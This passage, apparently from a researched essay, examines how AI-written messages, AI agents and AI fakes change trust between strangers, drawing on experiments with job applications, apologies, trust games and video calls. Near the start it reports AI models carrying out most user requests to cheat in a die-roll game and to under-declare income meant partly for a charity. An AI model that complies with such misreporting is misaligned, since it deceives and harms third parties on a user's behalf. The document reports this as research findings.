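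Dishonesty could therefore rise even if people don't ask for it more often. In the die-roll game, 55 of the 390 people, or 14%, asked the AI model to cheat as much as possible. If human agents carried out 40% of such requests, about 6% of all tasks would end in full cheating, compared with nearly 14% if AI agents carried out 98% of them. People would also give cheap, always-available agents many tasks they would never have hired anyone to do.

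A tax experiment gave similar results. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they asked AI agents to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference. AI models carried out about 60% of the requests for full evasion, a smaller share than in the die-roll game but a larger share than human agents carried out.

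Warnings reduced the cheating, but a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on most models. The most effective method was to add a sentence to the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting. This would be hard in practice, since a company would need to anticipate every kind of lie its users might ask for. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may comply more or less often.

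Neither game involved deceiving another participant, so they are only indirect evidence about how people will treat strangers. Other experiments on delegation are more encouraging. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people acted more for the common good when they delegated their choices in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people were about as generous towards players who had chosen to let a language model decide for them as towards players whose decisions the model had taken over at random. But these games measure generosity and cooperation rather than honesty, and a generous person can still let an agent exaggerate the condition of a used car they are selling.

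People on the other side of a deal may also behave worse when they interact with a machine. Alain Cohn and colleagues found that people cheated about three times as much with a machine as with a person, and that dishonest people preferred the machine. A seller who would be honest with a human buyer might therefore try to fool the buyer's agent.

If agents do make people less honest, some loss of trust will be warranted, and it could begin with the agents' users. The Harvard trust experiments suggested that people judge others partly by their own behaviour, so someone whose agent lies for them may come to expect lies from other people's agents, and perhaps from other people. That would depend on whether users feel responsible for the lie. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions after delegating and found no clear pattern.

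## Writing that no longer shows effort or character

When people have no ratings or guarantee to rely on, they often judge a stranger by what that person writes. An employer reads a cover letter, and a landlord reads a note from a would-be tenant. The words prove little, since anyone can claim to have studied a job closely. But a careful message can still signal interest or knowledge, because writing one takes less effort for people who care or know the subject. An applicant who understands the job can say something specific about it in two minutes. One who doesn't might need an hour of reading first, and would do better to spend that hour sending a stock letter to thirty other employers.

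### A message that only sincere people bother to write

The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in 1973, with education as his main example. Suppose a good message is worth 10 to anyone who sends it, because it wins a reply. Writing it takes time and thought worth 6 to a sincere person and 14 to an insincere one. Sincere people gain 4 by writing and insincere people would lose 4, so only sincere people write. A reader who gets a good message can be sure its sender is sincere, however many insincere people there are.

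Now suppose AI cuts the effort of writing to 1 for both sincere and insincere senders. Everyone gains 9 by writing, so everyone writes. The reader learns nothing about sincerity from the message and is left with the base rate, the share of sincere people among all possible senders.

Whether it still makes sense to reply depends on the share of senders who are sincere. Say the reader gains 10 by replying to a sincere person and loses 15 by replying to an insincere one. Replying is then worthwhile only if more than 60% of senders are sincere. If 70% are, the reader replies to everyone and gains 2.5 per person on average, down from 7 when messages still showed who was sincere. Sincere senders are better off, because they get the same reply for less effort. If only half are sincere, the reader stops replying, and sincere senders lose the 4 they used to gain. Nobody has become less honest in either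 case, but the reader's decision now depends entirely on what they believe about senders in general. Generalized trust therefore matters more when messages reveal less about the sender.

A message can still signal sincerity when AI makes writing easier. If AI cut the effort to 1 for sincere people but only to 11 for insincere people, who would still have to invent convincing details, the insincere people would still not write. The outcome also depends on what the reader knows, because someone who has never heard of the tool will keep treating every good message as proof of sincerity.

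### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Online job markets are a good place to look for this effect, because employers there choose quickly among strangers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs such as building a website. Employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

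The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score about 1.6 million of them for fit with the job post. The score gave most weight to signs that the worker had read the post and understood the task, and less to good English and relevant skills, which a stock letter can also show. Near-copies of the same worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged only a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

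Before ChatGPT, even this small effort was informative. The same worker wrote better-tailored applications when they spent longer on them, and workers who sent better-tailored applications were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in tailoring as much as a $25.67 cut in the asking price, when the average bid was about $149. In the later period, the value of the same improvement fell to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less well tailored.

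The scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, so similarity between applications doesn't explain why employers lost interest. Employers could still see differences, but they learned less about the worker from them. However, a comparison of two periods can't rule out other explanations. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and busier employers may have read less carefully.

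Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months around April 2023, when Freelancer.com launched its AI tool. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a cover letter matched those in the job post. The link between tailoring and getting a message from the employer weakened by 52%, starting in the first month. It weakened by about half among employers who had recently hired on the site and by just over a quarter among the rest. Workers who had written the least tailored letters improved the most when they got the tool, which would make it harder for employers to tell them from the others.

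Employers also gave workers who had not used the tool less credit for tailoring their letters. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. People who wrote their own letters may have been hurt by other people's use of AI, as the model predicts when readers can't tell the two kinds of letter apart. However, some of the letters written without the tool probably came from ChatGPT, and the site's records could not show which.

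It is less clear how much this has changed who gets work. Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to simulate a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to require higher pay, so they lost out when employers chose mainly on price. Employers ended up about as well off, because lower pay made up for the workers' lower ability.

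The real market has not gone that far, since employers still placed some value on tailoring in 2024. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay in the five months after the tool's launch. But these totals could stay the same even if different people got the jobs.

Better letters do not necessarily help the people who send them, either. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. The paper also reports that recruiters placed more value on good letters written by people once they learned that applicants were using language models. Writing without AI could therefore become a stronger signal, but only where readers can tell who has done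 it.

### When AI makes ability easier to see

AI can also make a message more informative, if it helps able people more than others. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe the quality of a pitch as

s = a + e + b + ε,

where a is the sender's effort, e is expertise, b is the boost from AI and ε is luck. In this model all senders find the same amount of effort worthwhile, so effort does not help the reader tell them apart. The reader's average squared error in judging expertise is (1 − ρ²)σ², where σ² is the variance of expertise and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch.

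Suppose expertise and luck both have a variance of 1. Without AI, ρ² is 1/(1 + 1), so the error is 0.5, compared with 1 for a reader who ignores the pitch. If AI helps weaker senders enough to halve the gaps due to expertise, ρ² falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and the error rises to 0.8. If AI instead widens those gaps by half, ρ² rises to 2.25/(2.25 + 1), or 0.69, and the error falls to 0.31.

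Cowgill and colleagues tested the model with job candidates and entrepreneurs, who wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors judged each writer's expertise, and the researchers compared these judgements with the writers' real backgrounds. Access to ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike, and increased errors in the judgements by 4% to 9%.

The opposite happened among writers from countries where English is not the main language. ChatGPT helped experts in this group significantly more than non-experts, and readers judged them more accurately. This is probably because clumsy English had been hiding what the experts knew. Once AI corrects the language, readers can see that knowledge in an expert's pitch, while a non-expert's pitch is fluent but has little substance.

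Before AI, readers who took these writers' poor English as a sign of carelessness or ignorance would therefore have been too wary of some capable strangers. AI can prevent that mistake by improving the writers' English. But when a job requires good English, AI can mislead readers about whether the writer has that skill.

### Apologies and thanks

Readers similarly use personal messages to judge the sender, but they look for feelings and character rather than skill. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, argue that people take the effort of putting remorse or gratitude into words as evidence that the feeling is real. With AI, someone who only knows that they ought to apologise can write as convincing an apology as someone who is sorry.

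In the first experiment, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. The plan met harsh criticism, and John sent a message either apologising to the participant or blaming them. Half the participants saw the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had written all the messages, so the two groups differed only in whether they saw the label.

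Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person were to write such a message, on a scale from 1 to 9. Khadpe and colleagues divided the rating for the warm person by the sum of the two. For example, ratings of 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold person gave a score of 9/12, or 0.75. A score of 0.50 means that both were rated equally likely to write the message, so it gives no clue to which kind of person sent it. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but this change was not statistically significant.

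A second experiment, with 280 people, added a message of thanks and a boast, and asked participants to rate how warm John seemed from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without the AI label | Warmth with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly lowered John's ratings for the apology and the thanks, but the small increases for the boast and the blame could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat AI-assisted messages as weaker evidence of character, good or bad, rather than as evidence of bad character. The results rule out an equally large penalty for every kind of message, but they don't firmly establish that AI softens the impression an unkind message leaves.

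Participants' explanations also suggest that few thought worse of John's motives. Asked why he had used AI, they most often said he needed help finding the right words. Only 9 of their 145 reasons were about a lack of regard for the other person. They did rate him as less competent when they saw the label.

If readers only discount the message, they fall back on what they already believed about the sender. A discounted apology may do little harm to a friend like John, whom the reader has come to know over years, but a stranger is judged by the reader's view of people in general. Khadpe and colleagues studied only an imaginary friend, so their experiments can't show how people would treat a real stranger who apologised with AI's help.

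### When readers don't know about the AI

Most messages carry no AI label, and readers who don't know AI was used may still give the sender credit for the writing. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this with 1,501 British adults. Each wrote at least 100 words on each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version, based on the person's own paragraph, a few bullet points or just a rating of how much they agreed. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

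About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI-assisted writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. These writers also seemed friendlier and less angry, and the odds that a reader would assign them a higher level of education were about five times as high.

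Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves, and found that the impressions were less accurate when the writing was AI-assisted. AI also made writers seem more alike, which makes writing a less useful signal of what someone is like. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded very confident gained only 2.6.

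To test whether such impressions affect trust, Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game. Each reader saw four paragraphs and could send each writer up to 20 pence, which the experimenters promised to triple. Readers sent 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 0.58 pence when AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer very little, and 2.49 pence when it had changed them a lot.

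The same people had written both versions, so readers gave the extra trust because of the prose, not because the writers were more honest. The results can't show whether readers were now trusting too much or had trusted too little before, because the writers never decided how much to return. The experimenters paid every reader one and a half times what that reader had sent.

The larger effect for heavily changed paragraphs, 2.49 pence, may partly reflect how little readers trust people who write badly, rather than a special effect of distortion. Röttger and colleagues selected these paragraphs by how much AI had altered readers' impressions, and AI usually altered them most when the person's own writing was weak.

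These readers gave AI-assisted writers more trust, while employers on Freelancer.com had learned to give less weight to polished applications. The difference may come from experience. An employer who hires the wrong person finds out within days, but readers in the trust game got no feedback about any author. Many everyday readers also get no feedback, so they may go on overvaluing good prose for some time.

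Writers have little reason to correct these false impressions. Most disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme, but warning them about it didn't change how often they edited the text or preferred it. In a later experiment, Röttger and colleagues had a system generate several drafts and choose the one closest to how extreme the writer would have seemed unaided. This cut the distortion by more than half, but it also made the writers seem less confident and clear, and the share who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%.

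### Looking for signs of a human author

Readers could protect themselves by discounting only AI-written messages if they could identify them. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether AI had written short self-descriptions from dating, job and home-rental profiles. They were right only slightly more than half the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

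Their guesses followed a pattern, however. People tended to judge a text human if it used "I", had contractions such as "don't" or mentioned family. These clues were poor guides to who had written the profiles, even though they seem sensible. A language model can also add them easily, and the researchers showed that text with more of them could seem more human than text that people had written.

Röttger and colleagues note that readers still generally struggle to recognise AI text, but practice seems to help a great deal. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often used language models for writing to judge whether AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one article. They looked for words that AI overuses and for subtler features such as formality and a lack of originality.

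The two results are compatible because the second study used experienced readers and whole articles, which offer many more clues than a short profile. A text message or a two-line apology offers hardly any. Even a perfect detector could show only whether AI had written the apology, not whether the sender meant it.

### Turning to other evidence

When readers learn less from writing, they can rely on other evidence. On Freelancer.com, the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a message from the employer grew 22% stronger after the AI tool became available. Readers in the ChatGPT pitch experiments wanted 6% to 9% more evidence of other kinds, such as background checks and market research.

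These alternatives also have drawbacks. A background check takes more time and money than reading a letter, so an employer with sixty applicants can't do one for each. A track record is quick to read but may reveal little. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's reputation, country and speed in responding to the job post together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

Relying on track records also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. After ChatGPT's release, workers who had not yet won a job on Freelancer.com sent about a fifth of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data. A thoughtful application had been one of their few ways to stand out. If employers ignore it, a capable newcomer may have to work for less until they have earned some ratings.

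Effort may still show in what people do with an AI draft. Cui and colleagues compared applications that the same worker had written with the tool and found that those the worker had spent longer editing were more likely to win a job offer. One standard deviation more editing time went with an offer rate 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference of about two thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may simply edit more when a job suits them, but the extra care would still be informative.

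Someone who receives an apology can judge it by what the sender does next, even though they have no rating to look up. If John spends his Saturday fixing the plan, he shows that he is sorry in a way that AI has not made easier. This works well between friends and neighbours, who will meet again, but strangers who exchange only a message or two may never get the chance to judge each other this way.

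## Suspicion that a machine is involved

Someone who receives an email drafted with ChatGPT may not know that AI was used, may suspect it, or may know because the sender said so. The same email can affect trust quite differently in each case. Recipients can also suspect AI when the sender didn't use it, and trust the sender less as a result.

AI often helps the sender when recipients don't know it was used. People felt closer to chat partners who used more suggested replies, but gave lower ratings to those they suspected of using them. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in two randomised studies with 492 people. Participants chatted by text, following a procedure designed to help strangers become friends. In emotionally engaging conversations, AI partners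 created more closeness than human ones, but only when they were labelled as human. These participants were talking to an AI system, not to a person who used one, but the result suggests that people can like what AI writes and still dislike knowing that AI wrote it.

### The replicant effect

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*, ran three experiments with Airbnb host profiles. Believing that AI had written a profile made people trust the host less only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. In a mixed set, they distrusted both hosts whose profiles carried an AI label and hosts they merely suspected of using AI. The researchers called this the replicant effect.

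One possible reason is that readers can learn something about a host from their use of AI only if other hosts don't use it. If every profile on a site comes from AI, readers can attribute that to the site. If only some do, using AI looks like the host's choice, and readers may wonder what kind of host would make it.

Suppose 60% of hosts are careful, and that 20% of careful hosts and 40% of careless ones use AI to write their profiles. A reader who can tell which profiles are AI-written should expect 43% of the hosts who used AI to be careful, compared with 67% of the others. The average across all hosts is still 60%, because higher trust in the others offsets lower trust in the AI users. If people distrust suspected AI users without trusting anyone else more, average trust falls, and the fall is unwarranted because the hosts themselves haven't changed. The Airbnb result alone doesn't show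 which of these happens.

### When a language model makes the decision

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five short games for money. ChatGPT could make the decision for one player in each pair. That player still received the winnings, so treating ChatGPT badly cost a person money. In some groups chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the player chose.

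When people knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, they became less trusting, less cooperative and slightly less generous.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Average amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating always pays more | 56% | 49% |
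| Cooperated in the stag hunt, where cooperating pays if the partner does too | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most popular choice when trying to match the partner's | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer when dividing 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

This caution was justified for senders in the trust game, because ChatGPT tended to return little, though it often sent money itself. In the stag hunt, caution was a mistake because ChatGPT always cooperated. Two players who cooperated got 8 units each, while a player who refused to cooperate with a cooperator got 5. The 30% who refused therefore gave up 3 units each and cost their partners even more. Participants received no feedback between games, so they could not learn when to trust ChatGPT.

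When participants knew that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT but could not find out, they behaved in every game much as people did when they knew a human was deciding. They expected others to use ChatGPT, and players did hand over 41% of their decisions. If people had averaged how they treat humans and ChatGPT in that proportion, the share sending money in the trust game would have been about 5 percentage points lower than with a human partner (41% of the 12-point gap).

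This result seems to conflict with the Airbnb experiments, where suspicion alone reduced trust. But people reading Airbnb profiles could use the text to decide which hosts to suspect. The players had only the rules of the game, so nothing made one partner look more like a machine than another. Dvorak and colleagues also asked 647 other people to identify ChatGPT's decisions. These people generally did no better than chance when they saw only the decisions, but usually did better when they also saw the reasons given. ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's. General awareness that AI is in use may therefore do little harm until something in a message draws attention to its sender.

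### When AI only supplies the words

Most AI-mediated communication leaves the decision with the person. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, tested this case with 1,082 people playing a game. If player A refused to trust player B, each got £1.25. If A trusted B, B could either keep £3.50 and leave A with nothing, or take £2.50 and give A a five-in-six chance of £3. The second, honest choice was worth £2.50 to A on average, so trusting made sense if at least half of Bs would make it.

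Some pairs could not communicate. In a second group, B could write A a message. In a third, B could either write a message or pick one of five promises that ChatGPT had written. A knew about this option and knew that most people failed to recognise these promises as AI-written.

| What B could do | As who trusted | Bs who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 42% | 46% |
| Write a message | 56% | 66% |
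| Write a message or pick an AI promise | 51% | 76% |

The option of using AI did not significantly reduce trust compared with ordinary messages. When B picked an AI promise, 57% of As trusted B, compared with 62% for written promises in the group without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Bs kept 78% of AI promises and 79% of the written ones. Bogliacino and colleagues had expected less honest people to prefer the ready-made promises, but found no sign of this. An A who trusted a B with an AI promise would have earned about £1.95 on average, so the 43% who refused gave up about 70 pence each.

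People who said nothing may have fared worse. Although they could send a promise with one click, 32 Bs sent no message, and only nine of their partners trusted them. Yet 21 of the 32 were honest, enough to make trusting them worthwhile. The numbers are too small for firm conclusions, but silence may look suspicious when a friendly message takes so little effort to send.

*Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* offers stronger evidence that AI wording can be harmless. Across two studies, 1,637 people played a trust game with real money. Some players could first write a message to win their partner's trust, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers varied whether partners learned about the AI and whether writers expected them to. AI help made little or no difference to trust, even when partners knew about it. People who had help finished their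 messages sooner, so they earned more trust per minute of writing.

That last result comes from saving time. Someone who writes a message in one minute instead of two and gets the same response has doubled their trust per minute, even though nobody trusts them more. But the study is important evidence that disclosure does not always do harm.

The main difference from the games in which ChatGPT took over may be that a person who uses AI to word a promise still decides whether to keep it, so the partner is still judging a person. The purpose of the message probably matters too. Readers of an apology want to know what the sender feels, and labelling the apology as AI-assisted made the sender seem colder. A player in a trust game mostly wants to know what the other person will do with the money.

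### Retouched faces and avatars

Video calls give people much more to judge by than text does. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, used recordings of 80 people who described someone they knew, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The researchers placed the clips in a Microsoft Teams window and made two altered versions of each. One smoothed the speaker's skin, improved the lighting and added a virtual background. The other replaced the speaker with an animated avatar designed to look like them.

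In two concurrent experiments, 2,000 Americans each watched six clips, half of them lies, and could earn a bonus for judging at least five correctly. Each person saw six clips of the same type in one experiment and two of each type in the other. The table shows how trustworthy the speakers seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of video | All six clips of the same type | Mixed clips |
|---|---|---|
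| Original | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| Retouched, with virtual background | 50.4 | 47.7 |
| Avatar | 48.5 | 41.9 |

Avatars lowered trust by about 2.5 points when everyone had one and by 8 points when only some did, much as the replicant effect predicts. Speakers in the original videos were trusted no more in the mixed set than in a uniform one. Averaged over the three types, trust was 46.5 in the mixed set and 50.0 in the uniform sets. In this case, distrust of AI users reduced trust overall instead of moving it to other people.

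The evidence on retouching is weaker. Retouching lowered trust by about 2 points in the mixed set and had no significant effect when every clip was retouched. But the difference between these two effects was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiments don't establish that retouching matters only when retouched and unretouched clips are mixed.

Distrust of the avatars may also have had little to do with AI. An avatar hides the speaker's face, and a paper mask might get the same reaction. One participant wrote, "I immediately don't trust people who use avatars," and complained that such people hide behind anonymity. The researchers had added the avatars afterwards, so the speakers had not chosen to hide.

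However, people did not accuse the avatars of lying more often. They judged 58% to 62% of statements true, whatever the type of video. Viewers of avatars paid less attention to eye contact and facial expressions and more to the voice and the story, but this did not change how well they spotted lies. People were right 51% to 54% of the time in every condition, barely better than chance, so AI could not have reduced their accuracy much.

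In the mixed set, viewers' confidence fell from 57 out of 100 for original videos to 53 for avatars. Given how often viewers were wrong, a little more doubt was reasonable. But doubt is also harmful if it leads an employer to turn down a good candidate who has improved the lighting in a video.

### What it costs to admit using AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The Transparency Dilemma* that disclosing AI use reduced people's trust in supervisors, subordinates and professors, across work that ranged from writing and data analysis to art. The study's 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however the person phrased it. It fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use.

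This gives people an incentive to stay silent. Suppose admitting AI use lowers trust by 10 points and being found out lowers it by 15. Someone who cares only about being trusted should admit it only if the chance of being found out is above 10/15, or two thirds. Since readers often fail to recognise AI text, the chance will usually be lower. The people who disclose will then mostly be those who value honesty for its own sake, and they will bear a penalty that less scrupulous colleagues avoid.

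Players in the ChatGPT games seem to have responded to this incentive. They delegated 41% of decisions when their partners could not find out, compared with 38% when their partners would know. The difference is small but statistically significant. Players considered secret delegation slightly more appropriate than open delegation.

The penalty probably reflects more than dislike of AI. In a passage quoted by Glessmer (2025), Schilke and Reimann (2025) argue that people trust someone who discloses AI use even less than an AI system that does the same job alone. They attribute this to confusion about roles. A professor who has AI mark essays may seem to have abandoned part of the job, whereas an AI system that marks them is doing what people expect of it.

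The two researchers developed this explanation in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They first asked 130 Americans about an acquaintance in human resources who had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns. They said that the practice was unusual and insincere, and that the acquaintance was not doing her job properly. But the researchers had asked them about what is common practice, useful and sincere, so it is unclear how many would have raised all these concerns unprompted.

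In the main experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. They trusted the director 0.46 standard deviations less than the other half did. They also rated the director's working practices as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice something unusual and then question the person's effort and sincerity.

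Random assignment shows that disclosure lowered trust and changed all three impressions. As Schilke and Reimann acknowledge, it can't show the order in which the impressions formed or whether they caused the loss of trust. People also particularly expect personal effort in a dismissal, so an AI-drafted notice about parking might have done the director little harm.

### Paying to punish AI users

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would spend their own money to act on their disapproval of AI use, rather than only give an opinion about an imaginary manager. Workers counted emojis in five pictures and earned a £1 bonus if they got all five right. Some could get the answers from an AI model. Then 491 British adults who had not done the task each received 40 pence, which they could spend on destroying the workers' bonuses,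 with each penny destroying five pence.

When the worker had counted without access to AI, participants destroyed about 10% of the worker's bonus on average. They destroyed 36% when they knew the worker had used AI for all five pictures, and workers lost more the more they used AI. Participants gained nothing from destroying the bonus, and spent about 7 pence on average to punish the heaviest users.

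The experiment measured resentment more directly than trust. The workers had earned full pay for almost no effort, so participants may have disliked the unfairness without expecting the workers to cheat them. Using AI to count emojis also leaves the worker with nothing to contribute, unlike using it to tidy up a letter.

Other workers reported their own AI use, and participants knew these reports might be lies. Workers who said they had used AI for every picture lost 32% of their bonus, compared with 11.5% for those who said they had never used it. A heavy user could therefore keep about 21 pence more by lying.

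Participants in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment destroyed slightly more of the bonuses of workers who denied using AI than of workers who had verifiably not used it. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that people doubted the workers who denied it. The difference was under two pence in the pound, and those workers did not lose significantly more than people who never had access to AI. Denials may arouse some suspicion, but honest workers lost very little money because of it in this experiment.

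### Expecting worse of other people

Suspicion depends partly on how much people think others use AI. In a 2024 paper with more than 1,200 participants, Zoe Purcell and colleagues found that people believed others would use AI communication tools more than they would themselves. They also did not expect others to stick to uses that they considered acceptable. In the Harvard trust experiments, by contrast, people seemed to judge others by their own honesty.

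People who overestimate how much others use AI will wrongly suspect some honest writers. Suppose AI wrote 30 of the 100 messages someone receives, but they think it wrote 60. Even if they correctly spot all 30, they will also suspect 30 messages that people wrote themselves, so half of their suspicions will be wrong.

Participants in the ChatGPT games may have overestimated how often others handed over their decisions. When asked how likely others were to do so, their average answer was well above the middle of the scale, but players handed over fewer than half of their decisions. The comparison is loose because the scale did not ask for a percentage.

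Purcell and colleagues also found that people considered secret AI use less acceptable than open use, but only when they compared the two directly. Someone who receives a message with an AI label has no secret version to compare it with, so they may notice the AI without giving the sender credit for admitting it.

### AI takes the blame

Knowing that AI is involved can also protect people. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), American students chatted with a partner and tried to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner was secretly working for the researchers, and either agreed with the student or refused to compromise. Some students used WhatsApp and others Google Allo, an app that suggested replies. The analysis covered 98 conversations.

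Students trusted their partner more when they used Allo, whether or not the conversation went well. When the partner cooperated, trust averaged 5.8 with Allo and 4.8 with WhatsApp. When the partner refused, it averaged 3.0 with Allo and 1.9 with WhatsApp. After failed conversations, WhatsApp users put 84% of the responsibility on their partner, while Allo users put 64% on their partner and some on the AI. This difference did not appear when conversations succeeded.

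The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In the lifeboat conversations, the roles were reversed and the software took the blame. This could be useful if a badly worded suggestion really did cause a quarrel, because the two people could blame the software and stay on good terms.

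But the partner in this experiment never used a suggested reply and deliberately refused to compromise. The AI didn't cause the failure, so the students who blamed it put too little blame on the partner. If people learn that they can blame AI for their messages, some will do so for things they meant to say.

The results need confirmation because each version of the conversation had only about 25 students, and WhatsApp and Allo differ in more than suggested replies. The students with Allo could also use the suggestions themselves, and they wrote fewer words in a less formal style, which may have made them more forgiving. In the apology experiments, telling people that AI had helped write a hostile message did not significantly improve their view of its sender.

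### Whether the penalty will fade

If people distrust AI users partly because using AI seems unusual, that distrust should shrink where AI use becomes normal, as Schilke and Reimann expect. Once using AI no longer stands out, people may not ask whether it is lazy or insincere.

Comparisons between people only partly support this. Regular users of AI models increased their punishment less steeply than other people did as workers relied more on AI. In the 13 disclosure experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but *The Transparency Dilemma* reports that it did not disappear. In the ChatGPT games, experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference. Few participants could have had much experience, though, because the games used a version from ChatGPT's first months, when about half of the participants had tried it at least once.

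People who use AI a lot may have been more tolerant to begin with, so these comparisons can't show that using it changes anyone's mind. Repeating the same experiment over several years would be a better test. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) come closest, with 16 experiments on creative writing and 27,491 participants. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research, reports that people rated a text 6.2% lower on average if they thought AI had helped write it, and that the penalty stayed about the same throughout the study period. But these participants were judging stories, not deciding whether to trust someone, and readers may keep valuing a human author in fiction long after they stop caring who wrote an email from the bank.

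The replicant effect suggests that average trust could also fall and then partly recover as AI use spreads. In the video experiments, using an avatar lowered trust in the speaker by 8 points when only some speakers had one and by 2.5 points when everyone did. If the 8-point drop applied when half of all speakers used avatars, average trust would be 4 points lower than with no avatars. If everyone then adopted them, the loss would shrink to 2.5 points. Writing today is closer to the halfway stage, since AI produces a large share of public text but far from all of it.

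Familiarity with AI could also make people more accepting of disclosed use but more likely to suspect AI in unlabeled messages. Someone who uses AI every day may not mind when a colleague admits to using it, but also knows how easy it is to produce a warm message without meaning it.

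## Forged voices, faces and callers

Most people who use AI to write messages are who they say they are, but fraudsters use the same tools to pose as a bank, a grandson or a new friend. Their victims lose money. The fraud can also make the channel less useful for everyone else, because people who can't tell a real bank from a fake one may stop answering messages from either.

### How cheap deception damages a channel

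Suppose strangers make 100 calls a day to the residents of a town, 80 of them honest and 20 fraudulent. A resident gains $10 by answering an honest call. Answering a fraudulent one costs half of the residents $15 on average. It costs the other half $30, because they are easier to fool or have more savings to lose. Answering is worthwhile when the share of honest calls, p, is at least L/(G + L), where G is the gain from an honest call and L is the average loss from a fraudulent one. The first group should therefore answer if at least 15/25, or 60%, of calls are honest, and the second if at least 30/40, or 75%, are. Since 80% of calls are honest, both groups answer.

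Automatic dialling then makes calls cheaper, and the number of fraudulent calls doubles to 40. Only 80 of the 120 calls, or 67%, are now honest, so the more vulnerable residents stop answering. Some honest callers, such as charities and polling firms, can't cover their costs when half of their calls go unanswered. If these callers made half of the honest calls and now give up, 40 honest and 40 fraudulent calls remain. The honest share falls to 50%, and the other residents stop answering too. They would have kept answering if the honest callers had stayed, because 67% was still above their threshold.

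Fraudsters can keep calling longer than honest callers because each call costs them almost nothing, and the money from one victim can cover the cost of thousands of failed calls. The residents' distrust is warranted at every stage, yet both they and the honest callers end up worse off.

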